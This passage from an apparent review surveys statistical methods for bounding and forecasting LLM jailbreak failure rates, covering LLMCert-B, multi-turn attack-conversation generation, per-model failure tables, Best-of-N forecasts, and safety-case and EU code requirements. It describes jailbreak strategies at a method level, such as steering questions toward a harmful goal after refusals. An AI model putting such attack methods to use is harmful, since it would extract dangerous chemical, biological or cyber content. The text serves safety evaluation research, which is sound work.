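A group at the University of Illinois has developed much of this work. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give biased replies to prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. Their method, LLMCert-B, begins the prompts with a random prefix drawn from one of three populations. The first consists of random tokens, the second of mixed instructions from known jailbreaks with some tokens changed, and the third of a jailbreak with noise added to its embeddings. They computed each bound from 50 samples at 95% confidence.

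GPT-4's replies to the gender prompts were unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak unchanged. With the mixed jailbreaks, the bounds on the unbiased share averaged 80% and 96%, so the fixed test had missed failures on close variants. But the automatic bias detector agreed with people in only 76% of cases, which adds more uncertainty than the width of many of the intervals.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended the method to conversations with several turns. They took 68 harmful goals, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime, and had language models write 100 related but less harmful questions for each. They linked questions with similar meanings into a graph. A random conversation is then a sequence of questions, which the team generated in four ways:

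- Pick questions at random, and put a jailbreak prompt before each with probability 0.2.
- Follow links in the graph.
- Follow links to a final question close to the harmful goal.
- Move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal, with high probability.

For each goal and each way of generating conversations, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the harmful information. These are the 95% intervals for the cybercrime goals, with the median taken separately for the lower and upper limits:

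| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Questions adapted to refusals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% to 94% | 54% to 81% |
| Mistral Large | 65% to 89% | 57% to 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% to 66% | 39% to 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9% to 31% | 32% to 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% to 21% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7% | 0% to 7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b look much safer against the attacks in the first column than against those in the second, so a failure rate means little without a description of how the tester generated the attacks. Nova Premier's interval matches the one for 50 conversations without a failure. At a failure rate of 7%, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding within ten conversations.

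The lower limits are more informative about real attackers than the upper limits are. If at least 72% of randomly drawn conversations succeed, an attacker can match that rate by drawing at random, and may do better by choosing carefully. An upper limit holds only for attackers who draw at random.

The same group has applied the approach to VLMs, though not to jailbreaks. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing populations of prompts. The group used it to generate driving scenes in a simulator and asked two VLMs simple questions about them, with 200 samples per bound. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time in clear weather and between 3% and 10% in heavy rain. The paper describes the failures as a critical safety risk, but the correct answer was always yes, so the model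 was wrongly rejecting safe turns. A tester could use the same kind of program to generate pictures that contain harmful requests.

Sampling adds uncertainty from both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the replies. *BEAVER* (2025) removes the uncertainty from the replies by exploring a model's possible replies token by token and adding up their probabilities, which gives exact limits for a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also bounds the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues combined *BEAVER* with random sampling of prompts and found that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address on prompts drawn from their adversarial population.

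Bounds for single turns don't extend well to conversations. If a model is safe with probability at least 99% at every turn, whatever came before, multiplying the bounds guarantees only about an 82% chance that it stays safe for 20 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to get a stronger guarantee by grouping conversation states into clusters and bounding the risk within and between them. Wang and colleagues avoid multiplying bounds across turns by treating a whole conversation as one trial.

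### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A test that finds no failures may still show which prompts came closest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test query produces a harmful reply, even if that probability was tiny, and used the highest values to predict what a larger set of queries would contain. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$:

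$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-b}$$

The constants $C$ and $b$ are fit to the ten most dangerous test queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. That gives 0.046 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

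The team tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled replies and counted any that contained a key term from the instructions. Its average error was 0.17 on the probability scale.

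Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when an attacker tries each request many times. Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, so a single average rate gives the wrong answer. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ tries, then for a larger number $N$:

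$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The constant $a$ comes from the test data and is small when many requests are very hard to break. With $a = 0.3$ and 40% of requests broken after 100 tries, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 70%. In experiments on text models, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

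Both methods assume that the attacker keeps drawing from the same population that the test sampled. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecasts help a developer decide which failures to fix before release, but they don't put a bound on what a determined attacker can do.

### What breaks the guarantee

The most serious problem is that attackers choose which attacks to use. In a population of 100,000 attacks, a failure rate of 0.3% could mean that 300 of them work every time. An attacker needs to find only one and can then share it. Attackers can also use methods outside the population, where the bound doesn't apply. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another unless some assumption links the two.

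Dependent trials make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Testers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction for groups of $m$ related prompts with correlation $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 versions each, and the correlation within a template is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts. If no attack succeeds in the test, the upper bound is then roughly 1% instead of 0.3%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure.

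The bound also depends on whether a trial is a prompt or a single reply. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply worse than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the developers sampled five replies per prompt and didn't report how many were harmful, so nobody can calculate the rate per reply.

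When human red-teamers adapt each prompt to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts they send. A failed campaign can still be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Testers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign on a model they know is unsafe.

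If the judge catches only 60% of harmful replies, 1,000 trials with no detected harm bound the share of harmful replies at 0.5% instead of 0.3%. The bound applies only to the model version the tester sampled. A developer who trains the model on the failures needs a fresh sample, because success on the old prompts may come from memorizing them.

### Three kinds of evidence in one report

Suppose a developer puts a smoothed guard model in front of a VLM and blocks every request that the guard labels unsafe. The test set has 100 harmful written requests, each with its own picture of 224 by 224 pixels. With invented results, an evaluation report could state:

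| | Attack tests | Statistical bound | Smoothing certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Attacks obtained harmful replies to 35 of the 100 requests | At most 0.3% of attacks in the population obtain a harmful reply | The guard's majority label stays "unsafe" for 80 of the 100 requests |
| What the attacker may change | Each colour value by up to 16/255, with the text fixed | The wording and layout, drawn at random from a published recipe | The image by an L2 distance below 1.0, with the text fixed |
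| Confidence | People checked all 35 successes | 95%, from 1,000 independent trials without a failure | 99.9% for each request |
| What it leaves out | Better attacks on the other 65 requests | Attackers who choose or use other methods, and harm that the judge missed | Larger image changes, new pictures and any change to the text |

These results are compatible because the pixel attacks fall far outside the certified radius, which covers a change of only about 0.7/255 to every colour value, and the random population contains no optimized images.

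The developer can compare the attack tests directly with the certificate by also attacking the same system within an L2 distance of 1.0. If those attacks break 5 requests, the number that some attacker could break within that distance is between 5 and 20, apart from sampling error. The report should also give the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for such a table. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other.

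### What safety cases and the EU code ask for

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe." For a model with dangerous capabilities, the evidence comes from stress tests of the safeguards. Real attackers may put in much more effort than testers, so the red team gets extra advantages. According to the paper, red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

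Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to make that connection. A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and a quantitative model estimates how much that effort deters misuse. A population bound could be one input to the model. At a failure rate of at most 0.3%, an attacker who picks attacks at random needs at least 330 tries on average to succeed, which takes a long time if the service bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. But a skilled attacker may need far fewer, so the red team's estimate would still be needed.

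In the EU, the main guidance is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk under the Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists adversarial testing, simulations and monitoring after release among the chapter's methods for analysing risks.

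The chapter's Appendix 3.5 requires evaluations by independent outside experts, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator or its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

Appendix 3.2 sets a standard for how hard evaluators must try to draw out harmful behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes it as requiring at least state-of-the-art methods that match the capabilities of potential misusers. Its examples include fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and allowing it more computation. A random sample from a fixed population alone wouldn't meet that standard, because it represents an attacker who doesn't try to choose the best attack.
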